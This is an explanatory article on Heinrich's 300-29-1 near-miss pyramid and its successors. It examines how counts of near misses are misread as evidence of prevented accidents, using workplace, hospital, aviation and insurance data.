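# Near-miss ratios and the Heinrich safety pyramid as evidence of prevented accidents

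## How a count of near misses becomes a claim about prevented accidents

A near-miss ratio compares the number of events that could have hurt somebody but did not with the number that did. The best-known ratio comes from H. W. Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, who estimated in 1931 that for every accident causing a major injury there are 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that injure nobody. Safety trainers usually draw these numbers as a pyramid, with the 300 at the base and the major injury at the top. Employers and regulators use the pyramid to predict injuries and to argue for collecting near-miss reports. Some also use it to claim credit for preventing accidents, and people can make the same claim wherever they count failures that somebody caught, such as in hospital wards or when monitoring AI systems.

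Suppose a factory records 600 near misses in a year. One manager divides by 300 and concludes that two major injuries are due. Another does the same calculation but draws the opposite conclusion, telling the board that the factory's safeguards prevented two major injuries.

Both readings are in everyday use. The U.S. Air Force's *Too many incidents*, a graphic of the triangle, presents the ratio as a forecast that 29 minor injuries will occur for every 300 near misses. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Reporting near misses*, updated in August 2025, describes a near miss as a sign of an accident waiting to happen and puts the ratio at about 300 near misses for every serious injury or fatality. Heinrich's own estimate was less severe. The safety consultant Manuele (2011) points out in *Reviewing Heinrich* that Heinrich counted as "major" any injury reported to an insurer or to the state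 compensation commissioner, and as "minor" a scratch or bruise that needed only first aid. Most of Heinrich's major injuries were not even fractures. If the forecast were right, 600 near misses would therefore mean two insurance cases and probably no deaths.

Advice to employers sometimes presents a high ratio of near misses to accidents as a sign of successful prevention. Quentic, which sells safety software, tells customers that near-miss reports should far outnumber serious accidents, and that a pyramid with this shape reflects very safe work. SAIF, a workers' compensation insurer, suggests in its leaflet *Near miss reporting* that employers track the ratio of non-injury incidents to injuries, with the goal of having more non-injury incidents. In trucking, Fontana notes in *How driver coaching reduces collisions, according to AI dashcam data* that near misses outnumber collisions seven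 to one, and takes this to show that driver-assistance and vehicle-tracking technology can prevent incidents.

Wallace, Mamrol and Finley (2017), in *Promote a Culture of Safety with Good Catch Reports*, divided Pennsylvania hospitals' reports of "good catches" by their reports of serious events. The ratio rose from 5.6 in 2005 to 10.3 in 2016, and they call the increase positive. Reported serious events fell about 12%, from 6,008 to 5,269, but good-catch reports rose 61%, from 33,777 to 54,472, so most of the increase in the ratio came from extra good-catch reports.

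The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same company. The metals manufacturer Alleima recorded 1,269 near misses and 36 lost-time injuries (injuries that keep someone off work) in 2023, and 1,185 near misses and 38 lost-time injuries in 2024. If near misses are treated as warnings, there were fewer warnings in 2024, but if the goal is many near misses per injury, 2024 was the worse year because the ratio fell from 35 to 31.

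### Lucky escapes and caught failures

Much of the trouble lies in the term "near miss", which means an event that could have caused harm but did not. The term covers two quite different things. If a roofer's hammer slides down the tiles above a pavement and injures nobody, that is a near miss whether something stopped the hammer on the roof or it landed on empty pavement.

If it hits the pavement two seconds after a pedestrian has walked by, the near miss is a *lucky escape*: it ended harmlessly by chance, and no safeguard stopped it. If a workmate sees the hammer sliding and grabs it, the near miss is a *caught failure*, meaning that a person or safeguard noticed the failure and stopped it before it caused harm. An *accident*, by contrast, is an unplanned event that does cause injury, death or damage. (Heinrich also used the word for events that injured nobody, hence the "300 accidents"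 with no injury.)

*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which such events can happen, here the hours that people spend working above the pavement. A firm that doubles those hours can expect about twice as many falling hammers, even if its roofers are as careful as before. Alleima's workforce worked 11.3 million hours in 2023 and 12.0 million in 2024, so its near misses fell faster per hour worked than in total. The rate fell from about 113 to 98 per million hours, while lost-time injuries stayed at 3.2 per million hours.

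*Harm averted* is the expected harm without the catch minus the expected harm with it. On a busy street, where perhaps one falling hammer in fifty would injure someone, the workmate's grab averted a fiftieth of an injury. Above a fenced-off yard, the same grab averted almost no harm. Harm averted is always an expected value, because nobody can identify an injury that did not occur.

Official definitions of a near miss disagree about whether luck or effort prevents the harm. According to *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for Indian intensive care units, only a fortuitous break in the chain of events prevents the injury. Jefferson's *Good Catch/Great Save*, a hospital award scheme, defines a good catch as a near miss that did not reach the patient because of an employee's thoughtful actions. Wallace and colleagues counted 54,472 good catches for 2016, but that total includes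 unknown proportions of both kinds of near miss and of unsafe conditions that had not yet led to any event.

American aviation statistics show how much the mixture can matter. The government table *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* sorts reports by what kept the aircraft apart. In a "critical" case, chance prevented a collision. In a "potential" case, a collision would probably have followed if neither pilot had acted. In a "no hazard" case, the direction and altitude of the aircraft made a collision improbable whatever the pilots did. For 2011 the table lists 102 reports: 14 critical, 37 potential, 27 with no hazard and 24 that could not be classified. Counting all 102 as prevented collisions would include 14 that were avoided by luck and 27 encounters in which a collision was improbable anyway. Only the 37 potential cases, and perhaps some of the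 unclassified ones, may be collisions that pilots prevented. The share of potential cases also changes over time, from 56% in 1985 (423 of 758 reports) to 36% in 2011.

### What Heinrich's 300 events were

Heinrich's 300 no-injury accidents count as lucky escapes. In the definition Manuele reproduces, a no-injury accident is an unplanned event involving the movement of a person, object, ray or substance, such as a slip, a fall or a flying object, that could probably have caused injury or damage. This describes a worker who slips, falls and gets up again, and it doesn't involve anyone stopping the event.

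The ratio therefore describes how unchecked events turn out. Out of 330, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. If those proportions are right, they describe slips and flying objects, and would hold just as well in a plant with no safety programme. A manager who has counted 600 harmless events of this sort has counted no prevented injuries, because the events ran their course and happened to injure nobody.

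The mistake is easy to miss because the arithmetic nearly works. If someone had stopped 600 such events before they could cause harm, Heinrich's proportions would imply about 1.8 major injuries prevented (600 ÷ 330). That is close to the two that the manager reported to the board, even though the manager counted the wrong kind of event. Fontana's seven-to-one figure has the same weakness. If seven in every eight dangerous moments on the road end harmlessly, near misses will outnumber collisions seven to one even in trucks with no safety technology.

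If each event has a 1 in 330 chance of causing a major injury, independently of the rest, then 600 harmless events do not change the chance for the next one, and a manager has no reason to think two major injuries are "due". Heinrich encouraged that idea by writing that a careless act occurs about 300 times before a serious injury results. Manuele objects to the word "before", since most serious injuries do not follow a long run of the same unsafe act.

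Luck can also be mistaken for prevention. On the same assumption, the chance of 660 events producing no major injury is (329/330)^660, or about 0.13. Roughly one in seven workplaces with that many events would therefore have no major injuries, even without preventing any.

### The five premises

Getting from a count of near misses to a quantity of averted harm takes several assumptions, and people seldom write them all down. There are five:

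1. Harmless events and grave accidents have the same causes. This is the common-cause claim. Without it, a fall in the number of cut fingers tells a chemical plant nothing about explosions.
2. The ratio of harmless events to grave accidents is stable, so that a figure from one place or decade holds in another.
3. The count follows what happens, and not how much people report.
4. Each caught failure would otherwise have led to harm at the rate the ratio gives.
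5. Nothing else would have stopped it.

*Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) lists shared causes and the triangle-shaped ratio as the two fundamental tenets of the theory that grew out of Heinrich's work. In practice, the need for an accurate count gets some attention. Quentic, for example, warns customers that a low number of reported near misses need not mean that few incidents occurred. Assumptions about what would have happened if no one had caught the problem get much less attention. A manager can treat near misses as a warning without these assumptions, but the claim to have prevented accidents depends entirely on them.

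An example from Manuele shows how wrong a rate can be when it is applied to a different kind of accident. A construction worker rides a hoist to the tenth floor and backs into an unguarded opening. Heinrich's proportions would give the worker a ten in eleven chance of escaping uninjured, which is absurd for a fall from that height. A colleague who pulls someone back from that opening has very likely saved a life, but a tally based on the same proportions would count the rescue as preventing only 1/330 of a major injury.

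A near miss counts as a prevented accident only if nothing else would have stopped the failure. Suppose a pharmacist spots a wrong dose that a nurse would have spotted at the bedside an hour later. The pharmacist's catch belongs in the records, but it did not prevent any harm, because the nurse would have caught the error anyway.

### Two formulas

A count of reports is the product of three quantities:

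Reports = events × share noticed × share of those reported

The *reporting intensity* is the share of all events that people notice and then report. It equals the share of events they notice multiplied by the share of noticed events they report. The number of events depends on exposure and on how often things go wrong per hour, flight or task.

Harm averted needs a different calculation, a sum over all the caught failures:

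Harm averted = Σ s × (p − q)

For each caught failure, *p* is the chance of harm without the catch, with every other safeguard still in place; *q* is the chance of harm despite the catch; and *s* is the severity of the harm. If a failure could cause several grades of harm, each grade gets its own term. *q* is not always zero. For example, Jefferson's scheme also rewards a "great save", in which the event reached the patient, with little or no harm, and an employee had to act at once to contain it. A lucky escape is left out of the sum because nobody caught the failure.

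The same number of catches can avert very different amounts of harm. Suppose there are 600 caught failures, *s* is one major injury and *q* is zero. If every *p* is 1/330, the catches averted 1.8 major injuries. If a later check would have stopped nine in ten of the same failures, the figure drops to 0.18. If 590 of the failures could not have hurt anyone and the other ten each had an even chance of causing a major injury, the figure is 5. Estimating *p* for real failures is hard, and people have tried several methods.

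In the formula for reports, the same increase can have different causes. Suppose 1,000 prescriptions a month at a hospital pharmacy contain a wrong dose. The pharmacists notice and correct a quarter of these, and they report 40% of the ones they correct, which makes 100 reports a month. Some months later, they file 300. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

| | Wrong doses | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Reports | Wrong doses nobody noticed |
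|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 25% | 40% | 100 | 750 |
| Errors triple | 3,000 | 25% | 40% | 300 | 2,250 |
| Noticing doubles, reporting rises by half | 1,000 | 50% | 60% | 300 | 500 |

The count is 300 either way, so it can't show whether the pharmacy is in trouble or getting better, though the difference for patients is large. When errors triple, so does the number of wrong doses that get past the pharmacists. When the pharmacists notice more, that number falls by a third. Reports could have tripled even if errors had halved to 500, provided the pharmacists noticed 75% of them and reported 80% of those. Noticing and reporting count equally in the formula for reports, but a pharmacist who notices a wrong dose can correct it, while a report protects nobody until someone acts on it.

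Wallace and colleagues describe a children's unit in Pennsylvania where reported good catches rose by 240% after it set up a "Great Catch" programme. The rise probably reflects more reporting, since it followed a programme designed to increase reporting. But someone who had only the number of good catches could not have ruled out that the unit was making more than three times as many mistakes.

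## Where the 300-29-1 ratio came from

Heinrich worked at the Travelers Insurance Company in Hartford, Connecticut, from 1913 until he retired in 1956. Before that he had worked in engineering and at sea. In *Revisiting Heinrich's Impact on Safety*, a Safety Labs by Slice podcast interview, the safety specialist Carsten Busch traces insurers' demand for people like him to laws that American states passed from 1911, which made employers pay for injuries at work. Employers insured themselves against the cost, and the insurers pushed them to prevent accidents. Travelers had 400 to 450 safety engineers, whom it lent to its clients to inspect plants and investigate accidents.

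These engineers had poor statistics. Heinrich's *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, a paper for insurance actuaries from about 1929, is largely a complaint about this. An engineer visiting a steel mill could learn that burns or falls were common there, but not why. If a worker took the guard off a lathe against instructions and got hurt, the insurers' code listed the injury under lathes and gears. Heinrich thought the real cause was that the worker had disregarded instructions. He wanted statisticians to distinguish the cause, the accident and the injury. In his example, an employee does something unsafe (the cause), collides with a fixed object (the accident) and breaks an arm (the injury).

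If the collision is the accident and the broken arm is only one possible result, it makes sense to ask how often people collide with things and break nothing. Heinrich gave no figure in the paper, but he soon gave one in the first edition of his book, *Industrial accident prevention* (Heinrich, 1931). There he estimated that a "unit group" of 330 accidents, a convenient number for stating proportions, divides into 300, 29 and 1. He was more confident about the general point than about the numbers. "Analysis proves", he wrote, that for every mishap that injures someone there are many accidents that injure nobody, but he described the figures as "estimated" from data "now available".

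### What counted as a major injury

Heinrich counted an injury as "major" if it was reported to an insurer or state commissioner, so the category included milder injuries than the name suggests. He wrote that not all of them involved lost working time, and that those that did would not necessarily lead to a compensation payment. He was inconsistent about this, since his sentence giving the ratio refers to "a major or lost-time case". In the 1920s few workplaces had their own medical facilities, and insurers typically paid for injuries that needed only a doctor. Manuele concludes that almost any injury needing more than first aid was a major one. The one major injury in 330 could have been a cut finger that a doctor stitched, even if the worker returned to work the same afternoon.

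Many people who use the ratio today put a death at the top. Manuele heard one speaker describe the 300 as unsafe acts, the 29 as serious injuries and the 1 as a fatality. A safety director whose company had one death and 30 injuries with days away from work in a year said this confirmed Heinrich's progression. But by Heinrich's definitions all 31 were major injuries, so to match his ratio the company would also have needed about 900 first-aid cases and 9,300 accidents without injury.

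*Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) reproduces a 2003 pyramid from the oil company ConocoPhillips that looks like an extension of Heinrich's. From top to bottom, it shows one death, 30 lost-workday cases, 300 recordable injuries, an estimated 3,000 near misses and an estimated 300,000 "at-risk behaviors". Recordable injuries are roughly those that need more than first aid, so Heinrich would have called everything in the top three layers a major injury. That makes about 330 major injuries to 3,000 near misses, or about nine near misses per major injury, compared with Heinrich's 300.

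Rebbitt cites figures from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which drew on a national survey of workers. For each death in Britain in 1990, there were 280 major injuries, 1,320 injuries that led to longer absences and 1,975 minor ones, or more than 3,500 injuries in total. Anyone who reads Heinrich's ratio as one death to 29 injuries therefore underestimates the number of injuries per death by a factor of more than 100.

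### Four editions, one set of numbers

Heinrich published four editions of the book, in 1931, 1941, 1950 and 1959. The ratio stayed the same in all of them, but his description of the 330 accidents changed. Manuele compared the wording. In 1931, Heinrich stated on a chart of the ratio that all 330 accidents had the same cause. He dropped that statement in 1941 and called the accidents "similar" and "of the same kind". In 1950 he added that they involved the same person, and kept this wording in 1959. He never explained the changes or mentioned any new data.

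Each version describes a different set of events. In the first, the 330 accidents could have happened to 330 different workers, as long as they shared a cause. In the third, one worker has the same kind of accident 330 times, which would take more than six years at one accident a week. Manuele asks how the same data could support both descriptions, and it is hard to see how they could.

Heinrich was also slow to say where the numbers came from. In the first three editions he wrote only that they followed "a most interesting and absorbing study". In the fourth, published 28 years after the first, he described it as a study of over 5,000 cases. In every edition he admitted that there were few data on minor injuries, let alone on accidents without injury.

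Manuele doubts that such a study was possible. If 5,000 cases followed the ratio, they would divide up like this:

- no injury: 5,000 × 300/330 ≈ 4,545
- minor injury: 5,000 × 29/330 ≈ 439
- major injury: 5,000 × 1/330 ≈ 15

Heinrich would have needed records of more than 4,500 accidents in which nobody was hurt. Companies very rarely made a record when a worker stumbled and walked on, so someone would have had to set up a special study to collect the data. The "same person" condition makes the task harder, because 5,000 cases would then mean about 15 workers with 330 accidents each. Manuele thinks no such database existed.

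Even if it did, the figure at the top of the pyramid would have been unreliable, because it would have rested on about 15 major injuries, and a count that small varies a lot by chance. If the 15 injuries were independent events, the usual 95% range for the true number would run from about 8 to 25. The data would have been compatible with roughly 180 to 540 harmless accidents per major injury.

Manuele's arithmetic leaves out the possibility that all 5,000 cases were injuries, and that someone asked the injured workers how often the same thing had happened to them before without hurting them. That would explain why Heinrich wrote "the same person", and it would not have required any files on harmless accidents. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the 300 came from workers' memories.

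Heinrich seems to have treated the ratio as approximate. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011), a blogger's close reading of the second edition, points to a passage where Heinrich wrote that the number of no-injury accidents would probably never be known exactly. Twenty pages later he printed another ratio, 1 to 82 to 2,553, which has more than eight times as many no-injury accidents per major injury as 300-29-1.

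The case records behind the ratio have not turned up, so nobody can settle the matter by checking them. Dan Petersen, who prepared a fifth edition with Nestor Roos in 1980, told Manuele that they had to rely entirely on the earlier editions. Travelers sent Busch papers Heinrich had written and some original notes. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a test of the pyramid on mining data by US government researchers, cites the lack of access to Heinrich's database as one reason others have struggled to replicate his findings. It adds that it is unclear whether his data covered a single workplace or a whole industry.

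### The 75,000 cases belong to another ratio

Heinrich's book contains a second well-known ratio, for the causes of accidents. He attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts by people and 10% to unsafe machines or conditions, and considered the remaining 2% unpreventable. He based these figures on 75,000 cases, of which 12,000 were closed insurance claims taken at random and 63,000 came from plant owners' records.

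Manuele connects these cases only with the 88-10-2 ratio. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* describes them simply as cases that Heinrich reviewed for his book, which could be read as meaning that they also support the pyramid. They would have been of little use for the pyramid anyway, because an insurance claim normally begins with an injury, so even a large number of claims cannot show how often accidents caused no injury.

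The larger study also had problems. Heinrich attributed each accident to either a person or a machine, never both. When Pennsylvania analysed 91,773 injury cases in 1953 without that restriction, it found hazardous conditions behind 92% of the nonfatal injuries and unsafe acts behind 93%, so at least 85% must have involved both. Busch, who is generally sympathetic to Heinrich, told Safety Labs by Slice that the data were biased because people who file an insurance claim are unlikely to write that the accident was their own fault. James Howe, a former safety official at the United Auto Workers union, told Safety+Health he suspects that Heinrich was "accurately reporting bad data".

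### Bird's 600 near misses

In 1969 the American safety specialist Frank Bird published a ratio based on far more data, about 1.7 million accident reports from nearly 300 companies. For each serious or disabling injury, he found 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents with no visible injury or damage.

The reports could supply the first three numbers because companies kept records of injuries and at least some property damage. Companies rarely filed reports when nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged, so Bird needed interviews to get the 600. *Practical Loss Control Leadership*, which he wrote with George Germain, explains that trained supervisors spent 4,000 hours confidentially interviewing workers about incidents that could have caused injury or damage under slightly different circumstances. Bird and Germain warn that the ratio covers only the accidents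 that companies reported and the incidents that came up in the interviews.

The upper layers of Bird's pyramid therefore come from company records, while its base comes from what people remembered and were willing to tell an interviewer. Different questions could have produced 300 or 2,000 incidents even if the work was just as dangerous. According to *Who Was HW Heinrich, What Did He Do* (2016), a blog post on the history of the ratio, Bird also said that the figures would be different for each workplace and time.

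Bird and Germain nevertheless concluded from the pyramid, in Rebbitt's summary, that if a company reports, investigates and prevents near misses and minor incidents, the whole pyramid shrinks and serious incidents fall in proportion. Bird's survey could not show this because it counted events of each kind over a single period. Testing the conclusion would take data from before and after a company reduced its near misses and minor incidents.

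### The British ratios

Two British studies followed in the 1970s. Rebbitt reports that Fletcher (1972) studied 50 plants of one multinational company, and that Tye (1975) used reports from 2,000 enterprises. The table lists their categories beside the American ones. Its last column shows the ratio of all events without injury, including those that damaged property, to all injuries.

| Study | Top of the pyramid | Lesser injuries | Events without injury | Events without injury, per injury |
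|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | 1 injury reported to an insurer or state commissioner | 29 first-aid cases | 300 | 10 |
| Bird, 1969 | 1 serious or disabling injury | 10 minor injuries | 30 with property damage, 600 without | 57 |
| Fletcher, 1972 | 1 major injury | 19 minor injuries | 175, damage and near misses together | 9 |
| Tye, 1975 | 1, listed as a death | 3 minor injuries, 50 first-aid cases | 80 with property damage, 400 without | 9 |

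No two of the four pyramids have the same layers, although they look alike side by side. Tye separated first-aid cases from other minor injuries. Fletcher combined damage and near misses, while Bird kept them apart. Tye's top layer probably included serious injuries as well as deaths. Rebbitt's table lists only deaths, which would mean an implausible one death for every three minor injuries. Even writers on the subject mix up the layers. Rebbitt's table correctly lists Bird's 30 as property damage, but the pyramid drawing in the same article labels them near misses.

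The last column avoids one of these problems because it doesn't depend on where each author drew the line between major and minor injuries. Three of the studies report 9 or 10 events without injury per injury, while Bird's figure is about six times as high. Much of this gap may exist because Bird's interviewers went looking for harmless events, whereas Tye relied on what enterprises reported. The agreement among the other three is weak evidence of a common pattern, since nobody knows how Heinrich arrived at his 300.

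In the 1990s the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) used another top layer for the pyramid, injuries that employers had to report by law. For each such injury, it found 126 events without injury in oil production and 3,569 in construction.

### Busch's defence of Heinrich

Busch has long argued that Heinrich deserves a fairer reading. Busch's 2019 master's thesis at Lund University, *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, found that recent safety writers often attribute claims to Heinrich that his work does not support. These writers urge accident investigators to ask why an action made sense to the worker at the time, but they seldom ask the same about Heinrich. *Preventing Industrial Accidents*, Busch's 2021 book reappraising Heinrich, adds that few people on either side of the argument have read Heinrich, partly because his work has been out of print for decades.

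Busch's main point about the ratio is that Heinrich never presented it as a universal law. He told Safety Labs by Slice that Heinrich used it as a communication tool. Heinrich was writing mainly for managers, especially senior ones, who saw safety as a new and unwelcome burden, so he gave them short lists and numbers that were easy to remember. Busch thinks this worked too well, because people remembered the ratio without the message it was meant to convey.

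Heinrich argued that chance largely decides how badly an accident hurts someone, but that people can usually prevent the accident itself. A worker who slips on an oily floor may get up unhurt or break a hip, but the hazard is the same, so a company can clean the floor without waiting for a serious injury. In the second edition, he complained that accident prevention was "misdirected when it is based largely upon the analysis of major accidents". *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015), an analysis of European accident statistics, similarly says he wanted to show that people can learn from the many minor accidents how to prevent the serious ones.

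Neither part depends on the number 300. If the true figure were 30 or 3,000, there would still be many chances to clean the floor before someone got badly hurt. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 3* (2011), a reply to an earlier book by Manuele, makes this objection, arguing that he worries too much about exact ratios and overlooks Heinrich's restriction to similar accidents, which rules out using slips and trips to predict refinery explosions. Petersen and Roos had already conceded in the fifth edition that the ratio does not apply to all situations and that the triangle for electricity differs from the one for handling materials.

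This is a good defence of Heinrich's advice. It also explains some oddities in the book, such as the second ratio of 1 to 82 to 2,553, which would be strange to include if he believed he had found a constant. But Heinrich encouraged the literal reading more than his defenders acknowledge. He subtitled the book "A Scientific Approach", repeated the same three numbers for 28 years and eventually linked them to a study of 5,000 cases. In the fourth edition he suggested that suitable research could show 500 to 1,000 unsafe acts or exposures to hazards for each narrow escape, though he said nobody had found such research practicable.

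Defending the ratio as an illustration also gives a manager no grounds for dividing 600 near misses by 300. Some of Heinrich's defenders accept this. Paul Difford, a British writer on accident causation, answered Manuele by pointing out that no research has shown Heinrich to be wrong, although nobody can check Heinrich's data because they no longer exist. Yet Rebbitt reports that Difford also rejects the idea that fewer minor injuries will bring a proportional fall in major ones, and thinks that no universal ratio would apply to a particular industry or company.

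## Whether the ratio is stable

Any factory that counts its near misses and major injuries can calculate a ratio between them, but people who use Heinrich's ratio usually also assume that it is about the same in other factories and other years. To measure prevention, they must also assume that the ratio stays the same after a safety measure. Suppose a factory lays non-slip flooring and its near misses fall from 3,000 a year to 1,500. It can conclude that major injuries have halved too only if the flooring left the ratio unchanged.

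A ratio may stay steady for decades because nobody changes how the work is done, then shift as soon as somebody does. Each factory may also have its own ratio that safety measures don't change. Heinrich's 300 would then be wrong for most factories, but each could still use its own ratio.

Assuming a fixed ratio is tempting because a hospital could then use harmless errors, which are common, to work out what had happened to serious ones, which are rare. *Can the Heinrich ratio be used to predict harm from medication errors?* explains that detecting a change in serious harm can take a great deal of time and money, whereas harmless errors are far easier to measure. Suppose a hospital has ten serious drug injuries a year and introduces a check that prevents half of them. It can expect five the next year, but a hospital that had changed nothing would also have five or fewer in about one year in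 fifteen, just by chance. Chance could not plausibly explain a fall in harmless errors from 3,000 to 1,500.

### What a safety measure does to the ratio

Gallivan and colleagues (2008), who study patient safety, used the example of Russian roulette to argue against a fixed ratio. The revolver has six chambers: one holds a live cartridge, two hold blanks and three are empty. Over many games, deaths, powder burns and harmless clicks occur in the ratio 1:2:3. To make the game safer, someone removes one of the blanks. Powder burns halve, but the chance of death is still one in six. Anyone who relied on the old ratio of two burns per death would wrongly conclude that deaths had also halved.

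The ratio in this game could have been steady for years, but only because the players kept loading the gun the same way. That steadiness would not have helped anyone predict what happened after they changed how they loaded it.

Workplaces have the same problem when their near misses carry very different risks. A site might have 3,000 slips a year, each with a 1 in 3,000 chance of causing a major injury, and 30 falls from height, each with a 1 in 3 chance. On average, the slips would cause one major injury a year and the falls would cause ten. That makes 11 major injuries in 3,030 events, or about one per 275, which is similar to Heinrich's ratio. The table shows the effect of four safety measures. Its last two columns compare the number of injuries a manager would claim to have prevented, using the old ratio of 1 to 275, with the number each measure did prevent.

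| Measure | Events | Expected major injuries | Events per major injury | Prevented, by the old ratio | Prevented in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,030 | 11 | 275 | – | – |
| Halve the slips | 1,530 | 10.5 | 146 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Halve the falls | 3,015 | 6 | 503 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Halve both | 1,515 | 5.5 | 275 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Harnesses cut the risk of each fall to 1 in 30 | 3,030 | 2 | 1,515 | 0 | 9 |

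Halving the slips removes almost half of all events but less than 5% of the major injuries, so the manager claims to have prevented about eleven times as many major injuries as he really did. Halving the falls prevents five major injuries but barely changes the number of events, so the manager gets almost no credit. Harnesses prevent the most injuries but don't change the number of events.

The old ratio gives the right answer only when the measure cuts slips and falls by the same proportion. In general, if *n* is the number of events of one kind and *p* is the chance that such an event causes a major injury, then:

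Share of events that cause a major injury = Σ(n × p) / Σn

A safety measure that only reduces the number of events leaves this share unchanged if the events it removes were, on average, as dangerous as all the events together. A measure that makes each event less dangerous, as the harnesses do, will normally change the share.

There are reasons to expect real safety programmes to remove mostly the milder events. Marshall (2015), in *Evaluación de la Incidencia de accidentes e incidentes en accidentes graves*, a project report on Chilean accidents, suggests that the pyramid may contribute to this. Companies commonly judge their safety by the total number of accidents. Most accidents are minor, so a company that wants to lower its total will work on those and may neglect the rare fatal ones. Manuele quotes a 2004 bulletin from DNV, a risk-management firm, which reports that companies managing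 small incidents well have fewer of them, but their rate of major accidents stays the same or rises slightly. The quoted passage gives no figures, so it is only a report of the firm's experience.

Gallivan and colleagues also suggest that preventing minor errors could make serious ones more likely. Surgical trainees learn how to recover from a mistake partly by watching experienced surgeons do it. If minor mistakes become rare, trainees see fewer recoveries, and a mistake later in their careers may be more likely to kill the patient. This is speculation, but assuming a fixed ratio rules out the possibility in advance.

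### Where one category ends and the next begins

The ratio also depends on where people draw the line between minor and major. Gallivan and colleagues use birth weight as an example. Weight varies continuously, so a hospital that wants to sort newborn babies into "normal", "underweight" and "grossly underweight" has to choose two cut-off points. By moving them, it can produce any ratio it likes from the same babies. To get Heinrich's ratio, it could call the lightest baby in every 330 grossly underweight and the next 29 underweight.

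Injuries also range continuously from scratches to deaths. Heinrich called an injury "major" if it was reported to an insurer or state commissioner, but he could have drawn the line in many other places. A line can move unintentionally, which affects comparisons over time. American insurers often sort injury claims by cost. *Workers Compensation Claim Frequency* (DiDonato, 2009) used an adjustment of 7.4% a year for medical costs between 1999 and 2003. At that rate, an injury that cost $48,000 to treat in 1999 would have cost about $64,000 in 2003. Without the adjustment, it would have moved into the category of claims over $50,000, and large claims would have seemed to become more common even if workers were getting hurt in the same ways.

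### Differences between places and kinds of accident

Gallivan and colleagues also looked for a stable ratio in hospital data. They found 11 studies of medication errors in which they could sort the errors into minor, moderate and severe. They excluded studies that relied on voluntary reports, because staff leave many errors unreported. They plotted each study as a point inside a triangle, with one corner for each grade of severity, so that studies with similar proportions would lie close together. The points were widely scattered. The 95% confidence region for the average of all the studies didn't overlap with the region for any single study, so the average didn't describe any of them well.

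The researchers behind these studies may have graded severity differently, especially since many had to judge how much harm an error could have done. Gallivan and colleagues accept this objection and reply that it is another case of the birth-weight problem. Their reply is a good argument against applying one hospital's ratio to another, but it doesn't settle whether the proportions would agree if everyone graded errors the same way.

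Their other hospital example shows variation that differences in grading can't explain. They sorted accident victims at an emergency department by whether the victims went home, needed a hospital bed, or died. The proportions varied greatly with the type of accident, and a very high share of people with self-inflicted gunshot wounds died.

International figures vary even more. Eurostat's *Accidents at work* gives 856 non-fatal accidents for every fatal one in the European Union in 2023. BTA's news agency report *Accidents at Work Claimed 90 Lives in Bulgaria in 2023* gives 2,197 non-fatal accidents and 90 fatal ones, or about 24 to one. An accident in Bulgaria is unlikely to be 35 times as deadly as one in the EU as a whole. Eurostat's *Accidents at work statistics* notes that a very low rate of non-fatal accidents may reflect under-reporting, for example where victims gain little by reporting,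 whereas a death is much harder to leave out.

EUROGIP's *Under reporting of accidents at work in Europe* (2023) describes a "ratio method" that some analysts use to estimate under-reporting, by calculating from a country's deaths how many non-fatal accidents it should have recorded. With the EU average as the ratio, Bulgaria's 90 deaths would imply about 77,000 non-fatal accidents, of which it recorded less than 3%. The method may be useful, but applying an average ratio this way assumes that the true ratio is similar across countries, so the results can't be evidence that it is.

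Comparisons within one country's records avoid some of these problems. Marshall's data come from a single Chilean organisation that insures companies against accidents at work. In mining, 3.5% of accidents were serious, compared with 0.2% in hotels and restaurants and 0.1% in health and social services. Hotels and restaurants had nearly twice as many accidents per worker as mines, but mines had about ten times as many serious accidents per worker. Comparing the two industries by total accident rate would have made mining look safer.

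### Changes from year to year

A ratio can look stable when it is slowly changing. Gallivan and colleagues plotted police records of injury accidents on British roads for each year from 1993 to 2003. The 11 points looked like a tight cluster, as they would if the ratio were fixed, but enlarging the plot showed that they moved steadily in one direction. The share of serious accidents fell almost every year and the share of minor ones rose, while the share of fatal accidents stayed roughly constant.

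They compare this with the revolver that loses a blank, and the comparison is fair for serious accidents. An estimate of lives saved based on the fall in serious accidents would have been too high, but one based on the total number of injury accidents would have been fairly close, because deaths remained a roughly constant share of the total. The British data therefore refute a fixed ratio between all three grades, but they don't show that total accidents were a bad guide to deaths.

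Changes in the mix of industries can also move the ratio. From 2022 to 2023, non-fatal accidents in the EU fell by 5%, from 2.98 million to 2.83 million, while deaths rose by 12. The number of non-fatal accidents per death dropped from about 907 to 856. Eurostat reports that the rate of non-fatal accidents fell most in health and social work, by 29.4%. If European care workers resemble Chilean ones, few of their accidents are serious, so a drop in those accidents would lower the ratio with little effect on deaths.

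American insurance claims are the evidence that critics of the pyramid often cite. The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), which analyses workers' compensation claims and helps set premiums, tracks how often workers claim for injuries that keep them off work. DiDonato, an actuary there, presented the changes by size of claim, relative to payroll:

| Size of claim | 1999 to 2003 | 2001 to 2005 |
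|---|---|---|
| Up to $2,000 | −34% | −27% |
| $2,000 to $10,000 | −21% | −19% |
| $10,000 to $50,000 | −11% | −18% |
| Over $50,000 | −7% | −25% |

Manuele uses the 1999 to 2003 figures to argue that fewer injuries do not mean proportionally fewer severe ones. He is right about those years, because the smallest claims fell almost five times as much as the largest. But the gap had nearly closed in the figures for 2001 to 2005, which NCCI had published well before Manuele wrote. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Frequency drop now includes big comp claims* (2006), NCCI found this "somewhat unexpected". In 2001 the smallest claims fell by 10.3% and those over $50,000 by 0.4%, but in 2004 the largest fell faster, by 6.8% against 3.7%.

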